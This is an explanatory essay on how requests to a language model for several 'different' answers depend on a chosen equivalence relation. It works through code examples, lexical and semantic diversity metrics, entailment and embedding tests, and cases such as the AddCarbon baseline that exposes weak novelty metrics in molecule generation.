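# Choosing what counts as "different" when asking an AI for several answers

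## What does a request for "different" answers leave open?

People often ask a language model (a program that has been trained on a lot of text and writes text in reply to requests) for more than one answer, such as five names for a shop, three proofs of a theorem, or ten test cases for a piece of software. Checking whether the model gave that many different answers requires a rule for when two answers count as the same, and most requests don't include one.

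Earlier attempts to get more varied output from models used prompts such as "Can you generate a different answer?" In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) object that such prompts do not specify what "different" means for the task at hand. Their table of eight task types shows how much the meaning shifts. If the question is how many divisors 196 has, the final answer should stay the same and only the solution strategy can vary. If the request is to name one Spanish-speaking country, the answer itself can vary. For a riddle, the creative elements can vary, and if the request is to name the largest Spanish-speaking country, nothing should. For the divisor problem, they replaced the general prompt with a request to solve it using a different strategy.

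### Classes and counts

Mathematics has a standard notion for the kind of rule that is missing. An *equivalence relation* is a relation between pairs of things with three properties. It is reflexive, so everything bears it to itself. It is symmetric, so if x bears it to y, then y bears it to x. And it is transitive, so if x bears it to y and y bears it to z, then x bears it to z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives "x and y are the same size" as an example. "Is at least as tall as" does not qualify, because it is not symmetric. Nor does "lives within a mile of", which is not transitive: a chain of near neighbours can stretch across a whole country. (Practical measures of likeness can fail in both ways.)

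A relation with all three properties divides the answers into *equivalence classes*, each made up of an answer and everything equivalent to it. Every answer belongs to exactly one class. If two classes shared a member, symmetry and transitivity would make all their members equivalent, so they would be the same class. Mathematicians call such a division a *partition*. Conversely, any partition defines an equivalence relation, in which two answers are equivalent if they are in the same group.

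Suppose a model, in reply to a request for French cities, gives "Paris", "paris", "Lyon" and "Lyons". Letter for letter, these fall into four classes. If capitals do not matter, there are three. If what matters is the city, there are two. The number of classes is the *distinct count*, so these four answers have a distinct count of four, three or two, depending on the relation. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark for variety in model output, use the same quantity. They draw k answers from a model, sort them into classes, and write

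$$\text{distinct}_k = |\{c_i \mid i \in [k]\}|$$

where $c_i$ is the class of the i-th answer, i runs from 1 to k, and the bars mean "the number of members in this set". With classes by city, the four answers above have the classes Paris, Paris, Lyon, Lyon. The set has two members, and distinct₄ is 2.

One relation is *finer* than another, and the other *coarser*, if it separates everything the other separates and more. In a pack of cards, "same suit" is finer than "same colour" because two cards of different colours always differ in suit, while a heart and a diamond differ in suit but not colour. Switching to a finer relation can never lower the distinct count, and switching to a coarser one can never raise it. For five answers, the count ranges from five, when each answer is equivalent only to itself, to one, when all are equivalent. There are 52 ways to partition five answers, and only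 one of them gives a count of five.

### Different what?

"Different" is incomplete until somebody answers the question "different what?" The philosopher P. T. Geach made a similar claim about "the same". Alston and Bennett (1984), in *Identity and Cardinality*, quote his view that "x is identical with y" is short for "x is the same A as y", where a count noun replaces the A. Geach drew on the logician Gottlob Frege's observation that someone handed a pile of playing cards and told to find "the number of these" cannot tell whether to count cards or complete packs. Alston and Bennett reject Geach's thesis. They argue that if a speaker has really picked out one thing with "a" and one thing with "b", then either a is b or it is not, with or without a noun. On their view, when a gold coin is melted down and recast, "same gold, different coin" only clarifies what the speaker's "this" referred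 to. Requests for different answers do not depend on this dispute, because five items in a list are already five separate items, and the open question is whether they are alike in some respect, such as method or meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides accept that separate things can be alike in a respect, as two men can share a surname.

Nelson Goodman's essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) explains why somebody has to name the respect in which things are alike or different. If "alike" means sharing at least one property, any two things are alike, and if it means sharing all properties, no two things are. Counting shared properties does not help either. Goodman treats a property as membership in some group of things, so any two of n things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. (Five answers can form 31 groups, and any two answers belong together to eight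 of them.) Whether things count as alike therefore depends on which properties somebody considers more important. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot is more concerned with their weight and the passenger with who owns them and where they are going. Goodman adds that the word "similar" becomes redundant once the respect is named, because "similar in having the same weight" just means "having the same weight". Likewise, a request for "five different functions, no two of which use the same method" means the same thing without the word "different".

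### Five functions

Here is a case small enough to count by hand. Someone asks for five different functions, in the programming language Python, that return the largest number in a list. The model replies with these (the letters are only labels, and all five functions have the same name so that the name makes no difference):

```
# A
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
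            best = x
    return best

# B
def largest(xs):
    top = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > top:
            top = x
    return top

# C
def largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-1]

# D
def largest(xs):
    first, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    if not rest:
        return first
    best = largest(rest)
    return first if first > best else best

# E
def largest(xs):
    if not xs:
        return None
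    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. B is A with the variable `best` renamed `top`. C sorts the list and takes the last item. D is recursive, which means that it calls itself, in this case to find the largest number in the rest of the list, which it then compares with the first number. E is A with a check at the start that returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", if the list is empty. The other four fail with an error on an empty list because they try to fetch an item that is not there.

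| Rule for "the same" | Classes | Distinct count |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | A / B / C / D / E | 5 |
| Same text, apart from variable names | AB / C / D / E | 4 |
| Same method | ABE / C / D | 3 |
| Same behaviour on all lists | ABCD / E | 2 |
| Same behaviour on non-empty lists | ABCDE | 1 |
| Same use for teaching algorithms | ABE / C / D | 3 |
| Same use for surviving empty input | ABCD / E | 2 |

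Did the model give five different functions? Every whole number from one to five is a correct count under some row of the table.

Some of the rows need qualification. A and B differ only in the name of one variable, which appears four times. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) treats renaming variables as the simplest example of an extraneous change. Renaming alters a program's written encoding but not its syntax tree (the nested structure of its parts), its instructions or what it computes. Readers who agree will count A and B as one answer and start from four answers.

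The two rows on behaviour differ because the request does not mention empty lists. *EquiBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can recognise equivalent programs, counts two programs as equivalent if they produce the same output for every *valid* input, with "valid" defined in the problem description. If the empty list is valid, E forms its own class; otherwise all five functions belong to one class. The request does not mention very long lists either. D calls itself once for every number after the first, and Python by default stops a program at about a thousand nested calls, so on a list of several thousand numbers D ends in an error while A, B, C and E return an answer. The table covers only lists of whole numbers short enough for D to finish. Allowing longer lists gives three classes by behaviour, ABC / D / E.

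The count of three by method is also debatable. *EquiBench* uses a recursive program and a loop as its example of two algorithms for one problem, and by that standard D is a separate method. But D still compares each number with the largest so far, only starting from the far end of the list. A strict teacher might call that a scan and count two methods, scanning and sorting.

For the last two rows, which functions count as different depends on what they will be used for, and the code alone doesn't show that. A student of algorithms who has seen A learns nothing more from B or E, but learns something from each of C and D. A programmer whose software keeps crashing on empty input gains nothing from a second function among A to D, but would benefit from E.

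### Why the relations do not form a ladder

Only some of these rules can be ranked from strict to lax, so a request can't always specify a rule by naming a level of strictness. Requiring the same text is the strictest rule in the table, because two functions with the same text also match in everything else listed there. The next strictest requires the same text apart from variable names.

Whether two solutions count as using different methods can depend on how detailed the comparison is. For *DivAlgo*, a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, Jangra and Muresan (2026) chose a pair of correct human solutions to each of 7,623 problems, after filtering for pairs that looked unlike each other. A language model then labelled every solution by its paradigm (the broad approach), its techniques and its data structures (the ways it stores its data). In 3,276 pairs, or 43 per cent, the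 two solutions have different paradigms. Counting pairs that share a paradigm but differ in technique raises the number of different pairs to 5,276, or 69 per cent. Also counting pairs that differ only in data structure raises it to 6,948, or 91 per cent.

Neither behaviour on all lists nor method is the finer relation, so neither is the stricter test of difference. A and C behave the same on all lists but use different methods, while A and E use the same method but behave differently on at least one list. Method gives three classes and behaviour gives two, but the higher count doesn't make method stricter, because E is a repeat of A by method and new by behaviour.

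Because the relations cross, anyone who cares about both has to say how to combine them. One option is to count two functions as the same only if they match in method *and* in behaviour, which gives four classes, AB / C / D / E. A much stricter option is to require every two functions to differ in both respects. Then at most two of the five can be kept, such as C and E, because there are only two classes of behaviour.

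Another option is to combine everything into a single score for overall difference. *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, a philosophy paper on such scores, argues that there is no good way of combining all the similarities and differences in various respects. For example, to decide which of two of the five functions, C or E, is further from A, one has to decide how much a new method counts relative to a new response to an empty list. The student and the programmer would weigh these differently.

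### Five candidate relations

Most of the rules that people apply to model output belong to one of five kinds.

- *Surface equivalence* is sameness of wording or written form, as in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), which reduces one-word answers to a standard form and compares them by exact match.
- *Semantic equivalence* is sameness of what an answer says, however it is worded; on the similarity scale of *GENIE* (2026), a measure of novelty, the top mark goes to answers that are interchangeable and differ slightly in their words.
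- *Behavioural equivalence* is sameness of outputs on every relevant input, which is the definition in *EquiBench*.
- *Structural equivalence* is sameness of method, key idea or internal organisation, and *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by AI agents, tests its measure of distance between methods accordingly: a copy with renamed variables should score near zero, and a different algorithm with the same behaviour should score clearly above it.
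- *Equivalence by purpose* is sameness for what the user needs; for Zhang and colleagues two answers are different if and only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, and *MemBubble* (2026) gives a language model the same definition and has it put every answer in exactly one group.

The term "functional equivalence" can be misleading in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use it for their relation in *NoveltyBench*, but papers on code often use it to mean sameness of behaviour. On short, non-empty lists, A and C are functionally equivalent in the programmer's sense, though for a student who is learning algorithms they are functionally different in the *NoveltyBench* sense.

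### What compliance means

Once the relation is fixed, a list of k answers complies with a request for k different answers if every item is a valid answer and no two items are equivalent. The second condition means that the distinct count is k. Five answers form ten pairs, and a single equivalent pair is enough for the list to fail. The distinct count also shows how far a list falls short. For example, the five functions above use only three distinct methods, so they are two short when compared by method.

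The validity condition is necessary because behavioural equivalence would put a function that returns the *smallest* number in the list in its own class. That function would raise the count even though it doesn't answer the request.

Some relations make a request for different answers impossible to meet. If only non-empty lists are valid inputs, all correct functions return the same number for any given list, so they form one class and no two differ in behaviour. The question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has the same problem, and Jain and colleagues enter "None" for it in the column for meaningful variety. Someone who asks for five functions presumably isn't asking for the impossible, which is some evidence that they have another relation in mind.

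The *intended relation* is the one that the person asking has in mind or needs. The *checked relation* is the one that a grader, a metric or a training reward applies. If the checked relation treats answers as different when the intended relation treats them as the same, a system can reach the required number by *padding*, which means adding answers that raise only the checked count. For example, five copies of A might respond to an empty list with an error, `None`, zero, minus infinity and a line of text, respectively. If the request allows any response to an empty list, the copies comply in full when compared by behaviour on all lists, but they count as one answer when compared by method.

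## What if any change of wording or form counts as a difference?

Rewording is usually the easiest way to pad a list, and it works whenever answers are compared only by their wording and form. The strictest such comparison is exact match, which treats two answers as the same only if they agree character for character. Under exact match, "Back up your files." and "back up your files" are two different answers.

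Checkers often normalise answers before comparing them, by changing capitals to small letters, deleting punctuation and reducing each run of spaces to one. The comparison is still an equivalence relation, and each further step can only make it coarser. But even mild steps can merge answers that differ in substance. Without capitals, "Polish" (from Poland) and "polish" (for shoes) are the same word. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which lines belong to a loop. Indenting the last line of function A by four more spaces makes the loop stop after one round, so the function returns the first number in the list instead of the largest. A checker that reduces each run of spaces to one would count the two versions as the same answer.

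### Counting shared word sequences

Exact match puts a slogan with one extra comma on a par with a completely new slogan. Overlap measures are more graded. They look at *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive words, and score a whole set of answers by how often its n-grams recur. A common one is *distinct-n*:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the set}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the set}}$$

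Distinct-n counts word sequences, unlike the similarly named distinct count in *NoveltyBench*, which sorts answers into classes and counts the classes. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, call the distinct-n ratio Unique-n and trace it to research on child language in the 1940s and 1950s, where a low value could point to a limited vocabulary.

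*Self-BLEU* is based on BLEU, a score for comparing machine translations with reference translations. For each n, usually from one to four, BLEU calculates the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the references. It then combines these shares and penalises texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each answer using all the other answers as references and averages the results, so a high score means little variety. The *compression ratio* is the size of all the answers joined together, divided by their size after a program such as gzip has compressed them. Compression programs replace repeated stretches of text with short pointers to an earlier copy, so a high ratio also means repetition.

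Take three versions of one piece of advice:

- Back up your files every week.
- Make a weekly copy of your files.
- Once a week, save your documents somewhere else.

They contain 5, 6 and 7 two-word sequences, 18 in all. Only "your files" occurs twice, so 17 are different, and distinct-2 is 17/18, or 0.94. Now take three pieces of advice that really are different:

- Every week you should back up your files.
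- Every week you should update your software.
- Every week you should scan for viruses.

The three sentences with the same pattern contain 19 two-word sequences. "Every week", "week you" and "you should" occur three times each, so only 13 are different and distinct-2 is 0.68. Self-BLEU gives the same ranking. It is 0 for the paraphrases, because BLEU multiplies the shares of matching sequences of each length and no two paraphrases share a three-word sequence. It is about 0.40 for the other set. By both measures, the paraphrases of one idea are more varied than the sentences with three different ideas.

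Distinct-n also depends on text length. Common words and phrases recur as a text grows, so the score tends to fall even if the writing is no more repetitive. Guo and colleagues offset this by randomly sampling 40,000 n-grams from each collection of outputs before computing the ratio.

Guo and colleagues compared six models on five tasks, from translation to story writing, and measured variety of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. In the 2024 version of the study, they report correlations of −0.14 between the vocabulary and meaning scores, 0.13 between vocabulary and sentence structure, and 0.55 between sentence structure and meaning. Variety of vocabulary therefore barely predicted variety of meaning. However, they measured variety across outputs for many different inputs, and the correlation could differ among several answers to one request. They also note that a model with random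 settings, before any training, can produce text with a very varied vocabulary and no practical value.

### Listing answers in one pass or sampling them separately

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) directly compares wording with content across several answers to one request. The researchers gave school maths problems to five Qwen3 models and collected worked solutions in three ways. In parallel sampling, the model answers the same prompt several times independently. In enumeration, it lists several solutions in one pass, so later ones depend on earlier ones. In iteration, the researchers prompt it for one more solution at a time and include the solutions so far in the prompt.

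They measured lexical variety with distinct-n, averaged over several values of n. To measure variety of calculation, they had another language model reduce each solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18, then divided the number of different steps by the total.

In one of their examples, 240 boxes are empty, which is 40 per cent of the total, and the problem is to find how many are full. Three solutions contain 84 two-word sequences, of which 66 are different, for a score of 0.79. They contain six arithmetic steps, of which four are different, for a score of 0.67. Two of the solutions do the same calculation in different words: 240 / 0.4 = 600, then 0.6 × 600 = 360. The third writes the percentages as fractions and gets the last step wrong, with 280 instead of 360. The arithmetic score is designed to ignore surface differences, but it still counts dividing by 2/5 and dividing by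 0.4 as different steps. If it treated fractions and decimals alike, three of the six steps would be different, the score would fall to 0.5, and the third solution would differ from the others only in its mistake.

The table below shows the five models' results as percentages. In each cell, the first number is for words and the second is for arithmetic steps.

| Model | Parallel | Enumeration | Iteration |
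|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 / 33.1 | 68.1 / 56.1 | 61.8 / 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.5 / 34.7 | 73.1 / 64.1 | 63.4 / 79.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4 / 31.5 | 70.2 / 57.1 | 70.1 / 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 33.1 / 47.7 | 72.8 / 61.2 | 60.3 / 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 47.9 / 30.7 | 66.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 62.0 |

Parallel sampling gave the least variety in every row, by either measure. Enumeration's lead is probably due in part to its smaller sets, which have less room for repetition. The prompt did not fix the number of solutions, and the models listed only 2.3 to 3.9 on average. Iteration produced about as many solutions as parallel sampling, more than four on average, so its lead is harder to attribute to set size.

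Troshin and colleagues note that answers with more varied wording often do not have more varied calculations. For Qwen3-8B, enumeration gave the most varied wording and iteration the most varied calculations. Under parallel sampling, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored lowest of the five models for variety of wording and highest for variety of calculations, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking showed the reverse. Greater variety sometimes came with lower accuracy. Accuracy was around 90 per cent in most conditions, but for Qwen3-14B it fell from 94 per cent with parallel sampling to 73 per cent with iteration, though the program that extracted the answers may have caused some of that drop.

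### One extra carbon atom

In one case from chemistry, a trivial program gets nearly perfect scores for variety. Researchers who build molecule generators, programs that propose new molecules for drugs or materials, commonly report three percentages. Validity is the share of outputs that obey the rules of chemical bonding. Uniqueness is the share of valid outputs left after removing duplicates. Novelty is the share that do not appear in the training set.

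Molecules are often written in a standard notation called a SMILES string, which lists the atoms along a path through the molecule. Different paths give different strings, so ethanol can be CCO or OCC. Chemistry software therefore converts each string to a standard, or *canonical*, form, and two outputs count as the same molecule if their canonical forms match. This is exact match after normalisation, so any change to the structure makes a new molecule.

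In 2019 Philipp Renz and colleagues showed how small a change can be and still count as a difference. Their program, AddCarbon, picks a molecule from the training set, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in its SMILES string, and returns the result if it is a valid molecule that the training set does not contain. Ethanol, CCO, might become propanol, CCCO. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of their work, gives AddCarbon's scores on GuacaMol, a set of benchmarks for molecule generators: 1.000 for validity, 0.999 for uniqueness and 1.000 for novelty. A program that only copied training molecules scored 0.000 for novelty. AddCarbon also scored 0.871 on a measure of how closely the outputs as a group resemble real molecules, ahead of several neural networks. The metrics detect only exact copies, so they miss minimal edits, which the summary calls the "copy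 problem".

Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation*, used AddCarbon to generate 10,000 molecules from another dataset, ZINC 250K. All were valid, 99.94 per cent were novel and 99.86 per cent were unique. AddCarbon's uniqueness score was higher than the published scores of five of the ten machine-learning methods they compared it with. They suggest that newer methods may fail to beat simple editing because those methods also produce variants of known molecules, only less directly.

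Researchers wanted novelty to show that a generator does more than copy, and counting every edited molecule as new is far too fine a distinction for that purpose. It is still chemically sound, since a small edit can change a molecule's properties. Methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon atom, for example, but methanol is much more toxic.

Several molecule papers from 2026 give the two metrics a smaller role. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models*, cite AddCarbon, move novelty and uniqueness to an appendix, and describe them as mainly sanity checks against memorisation and duplication. Their own numbers support that decision. Graph GA, a method that edits and recombines known molecules, scores 0.995 for novelty and 1.000 for uniqueness, against 0.939 and 0.848 for their model. But when the task is to design polymers with a given permeability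 to gases, the average error of Graph GA is 2.08 and that of their model 0.43. (Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation*, had given a similar warning, but two researchers worked on both papers, so these are not independent votes.)

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, also use the metrics as a safeguard. They had AI coding agents rebuild a molecular design tool and scored the results mainly on validity. A generator could get a perfect validity score by repeating one valid molecule, but uniqueness was between 96.9 and 99.6 per cent across the 24 attempts, so none of the rebuilt tools did this.

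*Atomic Design Transformer* (2026) reports uniqueness of at least 98.27 per cent and novelty of at least 99.54 per cent, and takes these scores as a sign that the model does not regurgitate its training data. AddCarbon scores above both thresholds, although it does little except regurgitate training data. The paper also counts distinct *scaffolds*, the cores that remain when a chemist strips a molecule's side chains. This is a coarser comparison, because adding a carbon atom to a side chain does not change the scaffold. *Zatom-2* (2026) measures novelty by distance instead of exact match. It finds the most similar training molecule for each output, averages those similarities and subtracts the result from one, so near-copies lower the score.

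*How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) still counts exact-match novelty and uniqueness among its measures of creativity. On one task, designing drug-like molecules, a model scored 0.99 for novelty but only 0.18 for uniqueness, so nearly all its molecules were new but most were repeats of each other. When uniqueness is low under exact match, it is also low under every coarser relation, because identical answers count as the same under all of them. But a high score doesn't show whether the answers differ in any way that matters.

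### When the request is for new wording

Sometimes a change of wording is what the person wants. Someone building a customer-service chatbot may need fifty ways to say "I want to cancel my order", all with the same meaning, so that the system recognises the request however a customer phrases it. A checker that compared meanings would count all fifty as one distinct answer. Raising that count would require adding sentences that ask for something else, which would spoil the dataset.

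Translation is similar. Guo and colleagues rank it low in creativity because the output should convey exactly the same meaning as the input. A learner who asks for three English versions of the French *il pleut des cordes* can get "it's pouring", "it's raining heavily" and "it's bucketing down". These differ in tone and formality, which is presumably what the learner wants. An advertiser who asks for ten slogans may want the same promise worded ten ways, because the choice depends on sound and rhythm. Someone naming a shop is also choosing mostly between wordings.

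Exact match is still too fine-grained for most of these requests. "Fresh bread daily" and "Fresh bread, daily!" are the same slogan, and "Baker & Son" and "Baker and Son" are the same name, so a checker should normalise punctuation and common abbreviations before comparing answers. It might also require a minimum number of changed content words, such as two.

Which aspect of the wording varies can matter as much as how many versions there are. In another study of molecule generators, *What to randomize matters*, Kaushal, Teige and Penmatsa (2026) trained small language models on only 1,000 molecules, written in SAFE, a notation that splits each molecule into fragments. They measured what they call the "genuine yield" of new molecules per 10,000 outputs, which was 15 when the training data had one string per molecule and 7,079 when it had about fifty spellings of each. A checker that compared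 canonical forms would have discarded all but 1,000 of those 49,450 training strings as duplicates.

SAFE strings can vary in the order of the fragments and in the order of the atoms within each fragment. Kaushal and colleagues compared these by building three training sets with the same number of strings for every molecule, 32,152 in total. The three sets were equally varied by exact match, but varying only the order of atoms led to 712 new molecules, varying only the order of fragments led to 1,026, and varying both led to 6,977. Someone who needs paraphrases for a dataset may likewise have to say whether the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both should change.

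## What if the answers must differ in meaning?

Semantic equivalence ignores wording. It puts the three versions of the backup advice in one class and the three sentences built on one pattern in three separate classes, which reverses the ranking by distinct-2 and self-BLEU. No program can look up what a sentence means, so in practice checkers instead test either whether each answer implies the other or how close the answers' embeddings are.

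### Two-way entailment

One sentence *entails* another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. "Anna bought a red car" entails "Anna bought a car", but not the other way round. Two sentences that entail each other are true in the same circumstances. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this two-way entailment to decide whether two answers from a language model mean the same. In logic, two-way entailment is an equivalence relation.

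Kuhn and colleagues wanted to distinguish a model's uncertainty about a fact from its uncertainty about how to phrase it. They sampled several answers to a question and went through them one at a time, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. For each comparison, they attached the question to both answers and gave the pair to a *natural language inference* model, a smaller language model that labels pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They did this in both directions. If both labels were "entailment", the new answer joined the group. If it matched no group, it started a new one. Comparing with one member per group is enough because mutual entailment is transitive, as long as the inference model makes no mistakes.

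The last step is to add up the probabilities of the answers in each class and calculate the *semantic entropy*:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

where p(c) is the total probability of class c. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). As three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

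Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the measure to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it did better than entropy over exact wordings. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the entropy of wordings. Grouping by meaning was fairly reliable on short answers. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the inference model was right 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another.

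*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applies the same grouping to a problem closer to a request for several answers. It estimates how many meanings a model could give, including those that a small sample has missed. Ecologists have a similar problem with unseen species. One formula the paper builds on rearranges the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates how much of the whole a sample has covered. If n answers fall into k classes, and f₁ of those classes have a single member, the estimate is kn/(n − f₁). For ten answers in four classes, two of which have a single member, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 meanings, so one is probably still missing.

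Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, use entailment while the model is still writing. Before each new word or part of a word, their program scores how strongly the unfinished answer and each earlier answer entail each other, and lowers the probability of continuations that would repeat an earlier meaning. This produced answers in more classes than ordinary sampling did with the same number of samples.

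### Closeness of embeddings

The other test starts from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, often several hundred of them. Models that produce embeddings learn to give similar lists to texts with similar content. The usual measure of closeness between two lists u and v is their *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

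The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths as vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A checker then needs a threshold, say 0.8, and counts two answers as the same if their cosine is above it.

The main advantage of embeddings is that they need less computation than entailment. Comparing 4,000 answers takes 4,000 runs of the embedding model, followed by arithmetic that needs little computation. The same answers form about eight million pairs, and in the worst case an entailment model would have to process every pair twice. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) therefore drops entailment, groups the sampled answers by the distances between their embeddings, and computes entropy over those groups.

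### Three pieces of travel advice

Suppose someone asks "How should I get to York tomorrow?" and a model replies "Take the train", "Go by rail" and "Take the 9:40 train".

An instruction by itself is neither true nor false, but when read as an answer to the question, each reply amounts to a statement about how to get to York. "Take the train" and "Go by rail" then imply each other. "Take the 9:40 train" implies "Take the train", but "Take the train" leaves the time open, so the implication runs only one way. Two-way entailment therefore puts "Take the train" and "Go by rail" in one class and "Take the 9:40 train" in another.

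For the other test, suppose the cosine is 0.85 between "Take the train" and "Take the 9:40 train", which share most of their words, 0.70 between "Take the train" and "Go by rail", and 0.60 between "Go by rail" and "Take the 9:40 train". (These numbers are invented for illustration, and real ones depend on the embedding model.)

| Test | Classes | Distinct count |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | train, rail / 9:40 | 2 |
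| Cosine above 0.9 | train / rail / 9:40 | 3 |
| Cosine above 0.8 | train, 9:40 / rail | 2 |
| Cosine above 0.5 | train, rail, 9:40 | 1 |

Two-way entailment and the 0.8 threshold give the same count, but each leaves a different answer unmatched. A threshold of 0.65 needs a further rule to produce classes, because "Take the train" would match both of the other answers, which would not match each other.

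### An answer to what?

Kuhn and colleagues had a good reason for attaching the question, because two texts can be equivalent as answers to one question but not to another. "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", because it isn't a statement. But the two are equivalent as answers to "What is the capital of France?" They aren't equivalent as answers to "Which city hosted the Olympic Games in 1900?", because "Paris" is correct and "The capital of France is Paris" doesn't answer the question.

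Attaching the question doesn't settle which details matter, however. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two groups and the model appeared unsure. The researchers thought the difference probably didn't matter there, but it would matter to a lawyer checking whether a contract from September 1998 came before the launch. Likewise, the difference between "Take the train" and "Take the 9:40 train" matters to someone already at the station but not to someone choosing between train and car.

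Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the right test is whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. They checked standard tools against this test, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each check. For embeddings, they paired a correct answer with a copy that changed only the key fact, such as "Paris" to "Madrid". The average cosine was 0.91, even though the answers contradicted each other. For entailment models, they paired a short correct answer with a long one, such as "It is Paris" with a full sentence that names Paris as the French capital. The average score was only 0.29. They picked these pairs to expose a weakness, so the low entailment score is compatible with the high accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues found on ordinary samples. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models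 via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) has similar cases. In one, two descriptions of mammals agree, but one adds "like humans and dogs", and two-way entailment separates them.

Embedding tests therefore tend to count conflicting answers as the same, and may reject real alternatives because they share a sentence pattern. Entailment tests tend to make the opposite error of counting answers that agree as different, so a model can pass one with a padded list by adding a small detail to each item.

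Hoche and colleagues' remedy is an embedding model that takes both the question and the answer as input. They trained it on sets of three answers to one question, two correct and one incorrect, to place the correct two closer to each other than to the incorrect one. Existing methods for spotting unreliable answers improved in 120 of 126 settings when they used this model. But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is sensible for trivia with one right answer but false for "Name a Spanish-speaking country", where "Peru" and "Chile" are both correct. Most requests for several different answers also have correct answers that differ in meaning.

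### Long answers

Two-way entailment counts two answers as the same only if each implies the other. Two essays on democracy could share 99 of their 100 claims and still count as different, so five essays would almost always count as five distinct answers. Embeddings have the reverse problem, since essays on one topic tend to be close together and may be counted as the same even when their claims differ.

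The usual remedy is to split each answer into single claims and compare those. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. They had a model write questions that each claim could answer, sampled new answers to those questions, and measured whether the answers agreed. For this step they also relaxed the test, so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The relaxed rule isn't transitive. "Take the train" would match both "Take the 9:40 train" and "Take the 10:10 train", but those two wouldn't match each other because they are incompatible.

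Comparing claims means counting distinct claims instead of distinct replies. If one reply about getting to York recommends taking the train, booking early and avoiding Fridays, and another recommends taking the train, booking early and sitting on the right for the view, the replies differ as wholes but share two claims. Together they contain four distinct claims. Someone collecting tips therefore has four, although the replies offer only one way of getting to York to someone who wanted two.

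Kayser-Bril (2025) compared whole lists in this way in *Are all LLMs the same?*, a piece for AlgorithmWatch. The experiment used about 300 lists of dates in world history from models by OpenAI, Google and xAI, with over 70,000 events in total. Kayser-Bril matched events by date because their descriptions varied too much. For example, "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" refer to one event, although strictly the two don't entail each other, since a bomber can take off and turn back. On average, two lists from ChatGPT shared 18 events in 100, and a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini shared 14.

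### Four thousand research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) contains the best-known count of distinct ideas by embedding. The study compared research ideas from experts with ideas from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote 4,000 short proposals on each of seven topics to do with prompting language models, such as safety, coding and mathematics. Each proposal had a title, problem, motivation, method and experiment plan. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.

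They then computed an embedding for every proposal and counted it as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier proposal on the topic was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 proposals (5 per cent) remained. The share of non-duplicates fell with each batch and their running total levelled off, so asking for more proposals would have added little. Expert reviewers still rated the model's best ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas. Both findings can hold because an idea can be new to the field even if the model produces it repeatedly.

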